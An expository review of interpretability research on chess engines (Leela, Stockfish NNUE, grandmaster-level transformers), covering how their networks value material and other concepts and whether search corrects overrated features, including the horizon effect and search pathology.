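More recent studies have examined transformers, networks in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away), but not material, mobility or king safety. The most accurate type of probe identified concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but this had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15.

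Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. When the researchers trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell for every concept:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
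| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

These figures are for the most accurate type of probe. Across all six concepts and three types of probe, the drops ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points, which is generally less than the "10–20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. They also report that its playing strength falls from grandmaster level to nearer amateur level in Chess960, which gives some support to this conclusion.

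The probe results are weaker evidence, because the probes themselves could be at fault. A probe trained on standard positions may learn to recognise a knight outpost partly by the pawn formations that usually surround it. If those formations are rarer in Chess960, the probe will fail even if the network still represents the outpost. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had just 240 positions to learn from. The experiment also did not measure how much value the transformer gave to an outpost in either version of the game. If it did overvalue patterns that no longer help, that would be a mistaken estimate carried over from standard chess.

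### Tracing features through Leela's network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly changed activations in BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project. For each part of each layer, they trained a substitute that rebuilt the output from 16,384 possible features, with at most 30 active on any one square. The substitutes captured more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs, so some of the network's computation remained unexplained.

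Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as an enemy knight, a possible exchange of queens or a threat of checkmate. Two features in the last layer followed the network's own value estimate, on the scale from −1 to +1:

| Feature | Expected to be active when | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | Predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | Predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

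Precision is how often the condition held when the feature was active, and recall is how often the feature was active when the condition held. The high-value feature was a fairly reliable sign of a high value estimate, but it was inactive in more than half of the positions with such an estimate. These features track the expected result, while others track particular pieces and attacks. Like a probe's accuracy, precision and recall cannot show what a feature does in the network.

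In the last layers, the features that most influenced a move were concentrated on the piece's starting and destination squares. This suggests why human concepts might be hard to read in the late layers of chess networks. By that stage, the network may have already used its general description of the position, and much of its activity may concern choosing a specific move. Lomasov and colleagues' transformer has a different design, so this explanation would need testing there.

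Lin and colleagues examined in detail a position where White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave 35.8% to capturing a knight with a pawn, which looks like a preference for material over winning. The lapse was unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 checkmate-in-one puzzles without search.

The interventions pointed to a different cause. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6% and the probability of capturing the knight fell to 1.2%. Removing the actual pawn from the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence. The pawn protects White's queen, so without the pawn, the queen seems to be in danger and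 the network becomes more likely to move her.

That explanation accounts for only part of the change. If the change had simply made queen moves more likely, another queen move, a capture on d7, should have become more likely too, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.3%. When Lin and colleagues directly altered the feature for queen exchanges, the probability of checkmate rose by less than 4 percentage points, compared with more than 60 for the pawn feature. The pawn feature clearly influenced the choice of move, but most of how it did so is still unexplained.

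The case also doesn't show whether BT4's value estimate was mistakenly higher for the knight capture than for checkmate, or whether the policy favoured the capture even though the value estimate was higher for checkmate. Lin and colleagues measured how their interventions changed the probabilities of moves, not the value output. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires comparing the values of the positions after each move with the policy's probabilities.

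## What does Stockfish's neural evaluator give credit for?

Stockfish's network gives each position a single score, and the search chooses the move. The network has no policy output, so there are no move probabilities that could conflict with its scores. For several versions, Stockfish also kept its old hand-written evaluator, so researchers could compare the credit a network had learned to give with the credit programmers had assigned.

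### How the network computes a score

The network's design, NNUE (the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse), comes from shogi programs. Adopting it immediately raised Stockfish's chess rating by about 80 Elo points. A player rated 80 points higher than an opponent should score about 61% against them.

Stockfish's search evaluates tens of millions of positions a second, so each evaluation must take little computation. Each of the network's basic inputs is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". There are 40,960 of these inputs for each king (64 squares for the king × 10 kinds of other piece × 64 squares for that piece), and at most 30 are true at once. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version where the first layer, fed by these inputs, had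 about 10.5 million weights. The three small layers after it had about 17,500 in total.

The program saves computation in the first layer. Each input adds its own list of 256 weights to a running total, and the program keeps one total for each king. When the knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the list for f3 and adds the list for e5 instead of adding up the whole board again. A capture takes one more subtraction. A king move takes more work because the king's square is part of every input to that king's total. The program runs the small layers in full for every position.

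Later versions have eight sets of small layers and choose one by the number of pieces $n$ on the board:

$$\text{set} = \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{4} \right\rfloor$$

A board with all 32 pieces uses set 7, and one with four or fewer uses set 0. The network can therefore learn different values for an active king in the middlegame and the endgame.

A second path skips the small layers. It gives each piece a value that depends on its square and the king's, then passes the sum of these values almost directly to the output. This makes credit for material easy to learn. The piece-square tables in the old evaluator were similar. In an example from Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, they gave a black king in the middlegame a lower value on exposed a5 than on g8.

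In Stockfish 18, the developers added inputs for threats between pieces, and in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they added inputs for pairs of pawns. Finding threats in the first layer of these versions would be weak evidence that the network had learned to detect them, because the developers supply threats as inputs.

### What the network learns to predict

AlphaZero learns from the results of its own games. Stockfish's developers instead give the network a large collection of positions, each labelled with a target number. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis, describes two possible targets for this kind of training: the final result of the game, or the score that another strong engine gives the position after a deep search. Developers can also blend the two:

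$$t = kq + (1-k)z$$

Here $q$ is the other engine's expected score, $z$ is the actual result, and $k$ sets how much the engine's score counts.

Today the scores come largely from Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish 18's new training system could use more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, according to its developers. For version 19, the team used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. It is unclear from the version 19 announcement whether game results also count towards the target.

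Leela's networks learned from games that Leela played against itself. Stockfish may therefore have learned much of an extra knight's value indirectly, by training on scores from Leela, which had learned that value from game results. Training on scores has an advantage because a score carries more information than a single result. If a position wins 70% of the time, a good evaluator's score can reflect that average, while a single game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss.

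The disadvantage is that Stockfish can learn Leela's mistakes. Suppose that in some positions Leela predicts that the side with more material will score 90%, but that side actually scores 60%. A network trained only on Leela's scores will predict 90%, one trained only on results will predict 60%, and one trained on an equal blend will predict 75%. The first network would overrate material even if its training went perfectly, because its targets contain the error, and training on more of Leela's scores would not correct it.

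### The hand-written evaluator

The old evaluator was a sum of 13 features, measured in hundredths of a pawn:

$$f(s) = c_1(s) + c_2(s) + \ldots + c_{13}(s)$$

The features have no separate weights because the programmers had already tuned the scale of each one. Material could contribute thousands of points, king safety and passed pawns hundreds, and the others usually less. (A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side.) Each feature had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two according to how much material was left.

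Besides material, mobility and king safety, the sum included threats, safe space in the centre and bonuses for particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Five more features scored how well each type of piece was placed. For example, rooks got a bonus on files without pawns in the way, and isolated pawns lost points.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluator had a feature called Winnable, which reduced the score in endgames that are hard to win despite extra material, such as a queen against a rook. The programmers had thus built in some of the knowledge that material is only a means to winning. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluator and relied entirely on neural networks, which have to learn this from their training targets.

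### How the two evaluators differ

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson ran both evaluators from Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions without search. They first fitted each evaluator's scores to differences in piece counts. The resulting piece values were close to the textbook ones for both evaluators, although the network's values for knights, bishops, rooks and queens were slightly lower relative to a pawn. In both, pawns gained value relative to the other pieces as the game went on.

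Next, they fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum of the 13 hand-written features, to the network's scores, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. The sum explained less than half of the variation in the scores. The rest could come from features outside the list or from combinations of features that a sum cannot represent.

Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values to divide the credit among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the improvement in fit from adding that feature, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose material alone gives an $r^2$ of 0.5, mobility alone gives 0.2, and both together give 0.6. Material adds 0.5 if it enters first and 0.4 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Mobility's is 0.15.

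| Feature | Network | Hand-written evaluator | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 1% |
| The other six | 0.009 | 0.026 | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the first. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluator did. But the hand-written column adds up to 1, since the features fully determine that evaluator's score, while the network's column adds up to 0.749. As a share of what the features explain, material is almost as important to the network (55%) as to the old evaluator (57%). Shapley values should also add up to the $r^2$ of the full fit, so the network's column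 implies that the features explain 75% of the variation, which is inconsistent with the reported figure of less than half. The shares are probably more trustworthy than the absolute values.

Winnable accounts for a quarter of the network's total credit, compared with 15% of the old evaluator's. This suggests that the network's score tracks how far an advantage can be turned into a win, as well as the size of the advantage. However, Winnable adjusts a score that already depends heavily on material, so some of its credit may belong to material.

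King safety accounts for a much smaller share of the network's evaluation than of the old evaluator's. Probes also found little agreement between the network's activations and the hand-written king-safety score. But Pálsson and Björnsson do not think the network leaves out king safety. In positions where the evaluators disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, the old one often overestimated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network seems to measure king safety by a better method than the hand-written formula used in the probes.

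Probes of the inputs and the first hidden layer showed that every feature became easier to read after the first layer. The probe's accuracy more than quadrupled for Winnable but hardly changed for space. Winnable and passed pawns were easier to read with fewer pieces on the board, and material was easy to read throughout the game.

The disagreements also showed that the network could detect some threats without search, including forks, attacks leading to checkmate and pawns about to promote, whereas the old evaluator needed a search to find them. AlphaZero's network has a similar ability, but it also learns a policy, which might have taught it to look for strong moves. Stockfish's network shows that learning a policy isn't necessary. A fork usually wins a piece within a few moves, so a network trained to predict the eventual result, or a good engine's estimate of it, predicts better if it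 gives credit for the fork before the capture. Pálsson and Björnsson found these cases by inspecting selected positions and did not measure how often the network misses a threat.

### Probe accuracy and importance

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether each of six features matters to Stockfish 15.1's play. For each feature, they replaced every training position that had it with other positions, then trained new networks on the altered data. Each altered engine then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one, with both searching 14 to 16 half-moves ahead.

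| Positions missing from training | Score against the normal engine | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

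The last feature was a control that the researchers expected to be irrelevant, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Leaving positions out of the training data also changed how the networks valued pieces. The network that never saw one side with a bishop pair and the other without undervalued the second bishop. The one trained without positions where only one side had a knight pair overvalued the second knight. Without positions where only one side had a queen, the network valued a queen about half a pawn lower, though it could still have learned much of the queen's value from positions with two queens against one. The researchers caused these errors on purpose. The training method was the same, and the second knight was overvalued because the data lacked the evidence against it.

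Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the normal network for the same six features. Probes detected the bishop-pair and knight-pair advantages almost equally well, although hiding the bishop-pair advantage reduced playing strength more than twice as much. Across the six features, the correlation between probe accuracy and the Elo lost by hiding the feature was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for small neural-network probes. Pálsson concludes in his thesis that a feature's probe accuracy and its importance are only moderately correlated. Even this correlation is uncertain, because with six features it would have to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

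For each feature, the researchers got a better measure by subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network that had never seen the feature from its accuracy on the normal network. With neural-network probes, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the Elo loss. The difference was more informative than raw accuracy because a probe can often guess a feature from other information that the network keeps anyway.

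Probes can also miss information that is present. The researchers trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, even though the reconstructions showed that the numbers contained this information. A neural-network probe became more accurate as the reconstructions improved.

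An accurate probe for material is therefore not enough to show that a network values material. Even the Elo test measures only how useful a feature is for predicting results, not whether the network treats it as good. Opposite-coloured bishops, for example, often make an extra pawn harder to exploit, so an evaluator needs to recognise them to reduce its score for the side ahead. Removing positions with them from training can make the engine weaker even if it has no preference for having them on the board. As Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge, the Elo losses may also include damage to related knowledge, because the removed positions had other features too.

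### Credit for individual pieces

Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), applied Shapley values to the pieces in a single position. He removed different combinations of pieces, always keeping both kings, and asked Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate each resulting board. He converted the engine's score $s$, in hundredths of a pawn, into White's chance of winning:

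$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368s}}$$

In one balanced position, White has two rooks and Black has a queen. Each rook gets a credit of +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the total is zero. Adding one rook to a board with only the kings raises White's chance from 50% to about 98%. Adding the second rook raises it only to 99.7%, since one rook is already enough to win.

The percentages flatten out near 100%, but the engine's underlying score keeps rising. By Spinnato's formula, 98.3% corresponds to a score of about 11 pawns and 99.7% to about 16, so the second rook would add nearly five pawns to the score in a position that was already won. An engine comparing these two positions would therefore choose the one with more material, although the extra rook hardly affects the result.

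A piece's credit also depends heavily on its surroundings. In one position, a free white rook contributed 0.56 to White's side, while a black rook trapped by pawns contributed only 0.32 to Black's. In another, White's own pawn counted against White because it blocked possible checkmates.

These figures describe Stockfish as a whole, not its network alone, because Spinnato gave the engine a tenth of a second to search each altered board. They are also averages over many boards with pieces missing, so a rook's figure doesn't measure how much the evaluation would change if the rook were removed in the actual game. Some of those boards could never arise in play, and when the engine could not evaluate one, Spinnato scored it as a draw. The method cannot assign credit to a king.

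### Corrections after the network

Stockfish's code adjusts the network's output before the search uses it. A copy of the evaluation code on Hugging Face, from before version 19, applies several hand-written corrections. The first compares the score from the piece-square path, a simple count of well-placed pieces, with the more detailed assessment from the small layers. If the two differ by 1,000 of the engine's internal units, the code shrinks the total by about 5.5%. This is probably a precaution for positions where the two scores conflict.

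The code then scales the score by the material left on the board. Leaving out a smaller term that the search supplies, the formula is

$$v = N \times \frac{77871 + M}{77871}$$

where $N$ is the network's score after the first correction and $M$ is the total material of both sides. If $M$ is 25,000 on a crowded board, a score of 300 becomes 396. If $M$ is 2,000 in an endgame, the same score becomes only 308. The likely reason is that an advantage is harder to turn into a win when few pieces are left. Because $M$ includes both sides' pieces, the correction does not reward having more material than the opponent. It encourages the side that is ahead to avoid unnecessary exchanges and the side that is behind to seek them.

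Another correction deals with the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The code reduces the score in proportion to the number of half-moves $h$ since the last capture or pawn move:

$$v \leftarrow v\left(1 - \frac{h}{199}\right)$$

After 80 such half-moves, the score has fallen by 40%. In *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (Ras and syzygy, 2025), an online discussion between programmers, Ras says his own engine does something similar because it encourages a losing side to play quiet moves. It also keeps a winning side from playing aimlessly until the limit is near and then making a bad move just to restart the count. Stockfish's reduction is mild enough that a large lead in material still earns about half its usual score just before the draw. Another participant, Uri Blass, suggests Stockfish's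 formula as a possible reason why engines can show a significant advantage so late in the count.

Stockfish 18 also adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search, which its developers say helps it judge stalemates and fortresses. Finally, the evaluation code keeps every estimate outside the range of scores reserved for positions solved in endgame tables, so no amount of credit for material can outrank a win confirmed by the tables.

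## Does search correct a value function that overrates a feature?

A value function without errors needs no correction from search. Suppose it scores every chess position by its result under perfect play, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A program that always moves to the highest-valued position will never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Singh and Yee note in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that picking the action with the best value is optimal in any task if the values are exactly right.

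An extra rook raises such a value only where it changes the result, so the program will never give up half a point for one. The program also can't move between won positions forever, because the position includes the counters for repetitions and the fifty-move rule. A move that allowed a draw under either rule would have a value of 0.5, so the program would avoid it.

### What an error of known size can cost

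Singh and Yee worked out how much a program can lose when its values are slightly wrong. They studied tasks with a discount $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. Suppose the estimates are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the program looks one step ahead. If it picks the wrong action, it may have overrated that action's outcome by $\varepsilon$ and underrated the best action's outcome by $\varepsilon$. Both outcomes lie one step away, so the mistake costs at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The program can make a similar mistake at every later step, and the total loss is at most

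$$2\gamma\varepsilon + 2\gamma^2\varepsilon + 2\gamma^3\varepsilon + \ldots = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Now let the program look $n$ steps ahead before it calls the value function. Each extra step of exact lookahead multiplies the possible error by $\gamma$, so the values that the program compares at its next step are off by at most $\gamma^{n-1}\varepsilon$. Putting that in place of $\varepsilon$ gives

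$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{2\gamma^n\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 1.8 for one step of search, 1.18 for five and 0.24 for twenty. Programs that plan with a learned model can also mispredict what happens next, and the bound in *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) has an extra term for that error. Chess engines don't need this term because they are programmed with the exact rules.

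The bound does not apply to chess. A win on move 80 is worth as much as a win on move 20, so $\gamma$ is 1. The numerator is then $2\varepsilon$ at any search depth, and the denominator is zero. The loss from each move is still at most $2\varepsilon$, but an error of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.04 per move, and 25 such moves could add up to the whole difference between winning and losing.

Adding a discount to chess wouldn't make the guarantee useful. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a win 40 steps away is worth only 0.015, so an error of 0.02 could hide it. Singh and Yee warn about this kind of case, where the task is to reach a goal and heavy discounting makes reaching it look hardly better than never getting there.

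### How errors travel up the tree

Neither the maximum that minimax takes on the program's own turns nor the minimum it takes on the opponent's can enlarge the largest error. If each true value $v_i$ has an estimate $\hat{v}_i$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

$$\max_i v_i - \varepsilon \;\leq\; \max_i \hat{v}_i \;\leq\; \max_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

and the same holds for the minimum. Repeating the argument at every level shows that the score at the top of the tree is also within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. But it doesn't show that a deeper search is more accurate. For that, the deeper leaves must have smaller errors, as terminal positions do, since their error is zero.

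If the evaluator overrates every leaf by the same amount, say 0.1, every move's score rises by that amount and the program makes the same choice. Unequal errors also leave a minimax choice unchanged if they keep the leaves in the right order, but they can change a choice based on averages, which depend on the sizes of the scores. The program chooses a worse move only if the error in that move's favour exceeds the error in the better move's favour by at least the true difference in value between the two moves.

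Terminal positions complicate this because they are scored exactly, without the evaluator's error. If the evaluator rates every unfinished position 0.2 too high, a program that can force an immediate draw, worth 0.5, will pass it up for a position worth 0.4, because it scores that position at 0.6.

### A capture, a quiet move and a forced mate

A small example shows which errors search can correct. The evaluator in it counts only material and scores a leaf as

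$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-m/4}}$$

where $m$ is the lead in pawns. Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan proposed this curve in 2007 after studying 405,460 computer games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Hair, in *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, a forum post, tested it on 343,789 other games between strong engines and found a very close fit. For example, sides two pawns ahead scored 77.3%, and the formula gives 76.0%.

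Hair also points out that the curve is an average and that the value of a lead depends on the position. In a separate set of faster games, sides a pawn ahead scored about 63.5% overall but only 55.4% when the lead arose between moves 13 and 25. He suspects that players had often sacrificed the pawn in the opening for better-placed pieces. An evaluator that counts only material would overrate the extra pawn in those games, even if the value it gave a pawn were correct on average.

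Suppose this evaluator has to choose among the following moves for White:

- The capture wins five pawns' worth of material, but it locks the board so that neither side can make progress. The evaluator scores it 0.947, and the true value is 0.5.
- The quiet move keeps a lead of one pawn. The evaluator scores it 0.640. The true value is 0.7, meaning the average score that strong players would get from there.
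- The mating move leaves material level but forces checkmate on the fifth half-move, counting the move itself as the first. The evaluator scores it 0.5, and the true value is 1.

For simplicity, assume that the material lead after the capture and after the quiet move stays the same in the lines that matter, and that neither player can force a repetition. A minimax search then gives these scores:

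| Half-moves searched | Capture | Quiet move | Mating move | Choice without the mating move | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.640 | 0.5 | Capture | Capture |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.640 | 1 | Capture | Mating move |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.640 | 1 | Capture | Mating move |

When the search looks five half-moves ahead, it reaches the checkmate and replaces a poor estimate with the true result. The program then passes up five pawns' worth of material, which is consistent with treating material as evidence of winning rather than valuing it above winning. Under this formula, the score for a material lead approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no lead can outweigh checkmate.

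Without the mating move, searching 20 half-moves is no better than searching 2. The capture is overrated by 0.447 and the quiet move underrated by 0.06, so the errors favour the capture by 0.507, far more than the true gap of 0.2. Every leaf after the capture still shows the same five-pawn lead. Only a search of 101 half-moves could reach a draw under the fifty-move rule, which would bring the capture's score down to 0.5 and make the program choose the quiet move. No engine can search every line that far. (Real chess has locked positions like this, among them fortresses.)

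All the bad choices in the table come from mistaken estimates. Without the mating move, however, the program would keep choosing material over a better chance of winning at any practical search depth.

An averaging search like AlphaZero's also needs time to act on a checkmate it has found. Some simulations that start with the mating move reach the checkmate and score 1, while others stop earlier and score 0.5. Their average passes 0.947 only when more than 89% of them reach the checkmate. But visits concentrate on the winning line as the search continues, which is how Leela recovers many wins that its network misses.

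### The horizon effect

A search that stops too early can also make a program throw material away. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between the evaluator and the rule for ending the search. In his example (retold in ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*), black pawns are about to trap and capture a white bishop on a4. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost, but an early program that looked three half-moves ahead could miss this.

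To see how this does damage, suppose material is level and Black will capture a trapped bishop on the next turn unless White distracts him. White has two pawns that can each be sacrificed with a threat, so that Black has to take the pawn first. With the material formula from the previous example, a search of three half-moves gives the following scores:

| White's plan | What the search sees | Score | What eventually happens |
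|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | A bishop lost | 0.151 | A bishop lost |
| Sacrifice a pawn first | A pawn lost | 0.360 | The bishop and at least one pawn lost |

The program sacrifices the pawn because doing so delays Black's capture of the bishop to the fourth half-move, just beyond the search depth. On its next turn, it sacrifices the other pawn for the same reason. Black then takes the bishop, leaving White five pawns' worth of material behind, with a score of 0.053. Searching five half-moves wouldn't help, since the program would plan both sacrifices and the search would still end before Black takes the bishop. Searching seven would show that the sacrifices only add to the loss.

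The horizon effect requires a loss that White can delay but not prevent, moves that delay it but worsen White's position, and a search that stops after those moves but before the loss. Most engines reduce the effect by continuing the search through captures until the position is quiet, and by searching deeper along forcing lines such as checks. They can still miss a quiet threat that takes several moves to carry out. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 called the horizon effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

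The sacrifices therefore came from a mistaken estimate, even if the program seemed attached to its bishop.

### When deeper search makes choices worse

The horizon effect occurs in particular positions, but in some games searching deeper makes the average decision worse, at least until the search nears the end of the game. Researchers call this search pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares two artificial games in which the players take turns cutting up a board and throwing away all but one part, until the last remaining square decides who wins.

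In what Nau calls P-games, each square is a win or a loss at random, regardless of its neighbours. In N-games, every possible move adds or subtracts a point, and the total along the way decides whether the final square is a win. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar prospects. In both games the evaluator was the share of winning squares left on the board. Nau measured how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one. These are his figures for games seven moves long with five choices per move, from 3,200 simulated games of each kind:

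| Moves searched | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In P-games, searching deeper made the choice of move closer to random. But at a search depth of six moves, the evaluator could recognise every winning leaf, and the mistakes disappeared.

This is consistent with the rule that taking maxima and minima never enlarges the largest error, because errors can become more frequent without becoming larger. Suppose a player has five moves that all lose, and the evaluator independently mistakes each losing position for a win 10% of the time. Taking the maximum makes the player's position look won if any of the five evaluations is wrong, which happens 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Nau also proved that, under certain conditions, when a game has enough choices per move,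 it becomes more and more likely that every move gets the evaluator's top score, so the program has to choose at random.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, is most pronounced when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions are dissimilar, and the evaluator gives few distinct scores. They also found that parts of chess could be pathological, although the game as a whole was not.

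Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether searches that average scores have the same weakness. They generated artificial games and varied the critical rate, the chance that any move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting they tried, and at 0.5 this effect almost vanished. They also proved that more search can worsen choices even if every leaf score is correct. If the search spreads its visits too evenly, it averages over so many bad moves by both sides that the scores for good and bad first moves converge.

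Chess has many unforgiving positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to judge the results and found critical rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. However, they demonstrated pathology only in artificial games, using a search that had no policy network to steer it towards good moves.

### Choosing among overestimated leaves

Taking a maximum favours leaves that the evaluator has overrated. Suppose a move leads to ten positions, each worth 0.5, and White can choose among them. The evaluator is equally likely to score each one 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one is 99.9%, so the move will almost certainly get a score of 0.6. If another move leads to a single position that the evaluator correctly scores at 0.55, the program will nearly always pick the worse move.

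If every move offered equally many chances for such errors, the inflation would mostly cancel out when the moves are compared. It distorts the comparison when one move leads to more choices than another, or to positions that the evaluator judges less reliably. The opponent's turns lower the estimates instead, since taking a minimum favours leaves rated too low for White.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's averaging search may suit a neural network because averaging lets errors cancel out, whereas minimax carries the biggest errors to the top of the tree. If 100 leaves have independent errors of 0.1 in either direction, their average will typically be off by only 0.01.

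But averaging does not reduce an error that all the leaves share. In the example with the locked board, every leaf after the capture is overrated by 0.447, and so is their average. Minimax doesn't correct a shared error either. It offers some protection against isolated errors, because White can reach an overrated leaf only if the opponent's other replies also look good for White. But when the board is locked, all the replies look good for White. An evaluator that overrates a feature in a whole class of positions is therefore harder for search to correct than one that makes larger but scattered mistakes.

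### Why deeper search usually helps

Researchers who first analysed minimax mathematically expected it to reduce errors but found that it increased them. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount that Don Beal called his own result "disappointing", and that two papers in 1982 traced the problem to his assumption that the true values of neighbouring positions are independent. In chess, a single move usually changes little, so the positions reached by different moves from a strong position tend to be strong too. One misjudged leaf is then less likely to reverse the assessment of a move.

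Chess games can also end early. Judea Pearl, another early researcher on pathology, showed that in one class of games, search avoids pathology only if the evaluator's error falls by more than half with each extra level. According to Nau, Pearl also found that the pathology disappeared when some lines ended early, at random points in the tree. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested the related idea that the evaluator has to recognise wins before the bottom of the tree. Minimax was pathological when the evaluator could recognise wins only at the bottom, but showed no pathology when it could recognise them at various levels. Chess engines find checkmates at many depths, as in the example with the mating move.

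Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argue that minimax works without any special property of the game tree if the chance of error falls as the search gets deeper. A chess evaluator that counts material should often meet this condition. A trapped piece is hard to judge, but once the opponent captures it, the piece count is right.

Both major kinds of engine play better with more time to search. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's playing strength grew more with extra thinking time than Stockfish's did. But these gains are averages over whole games, so they can hide errors that search doesn't correct. Suppose a deeper search halves the rate of wrong choices in ordinary positions, from 10% to 5%, but leaves it at 80% in locked positions. If one position in a hundred is locked, the overall rate falls from 10.7% to about 5.8%. The engine's rating would rise substantially,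 but it would still take material in locked positions as often as before.

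## Can a chess network see a win and still choose safety?

A network that plays without search makes the move with the highest policy probability, even if its own value output would rate the resulting position as lost. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of puzzles in which a Leela Chess Zero network ranks the winning move first partway through its calculation but ranks another move first in its final output. The winning move is usually part of a sacrifice, and the move that replaces it is most often a quiet one.

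### Looking ahead without search

A network can look a few moves ahead in a single pass from board to move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues showed this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied a 15-layer Leela transformer, which keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, on hard puzzles with one winning line. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations for a single square with those from a slightly altered board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land, the average effect on the right first move was equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was equivalent to a fall to 37%. A probe could predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned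 look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, and signs that the network considers more than one line of play. The results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Because both studies used puzzles, they don't show how much the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

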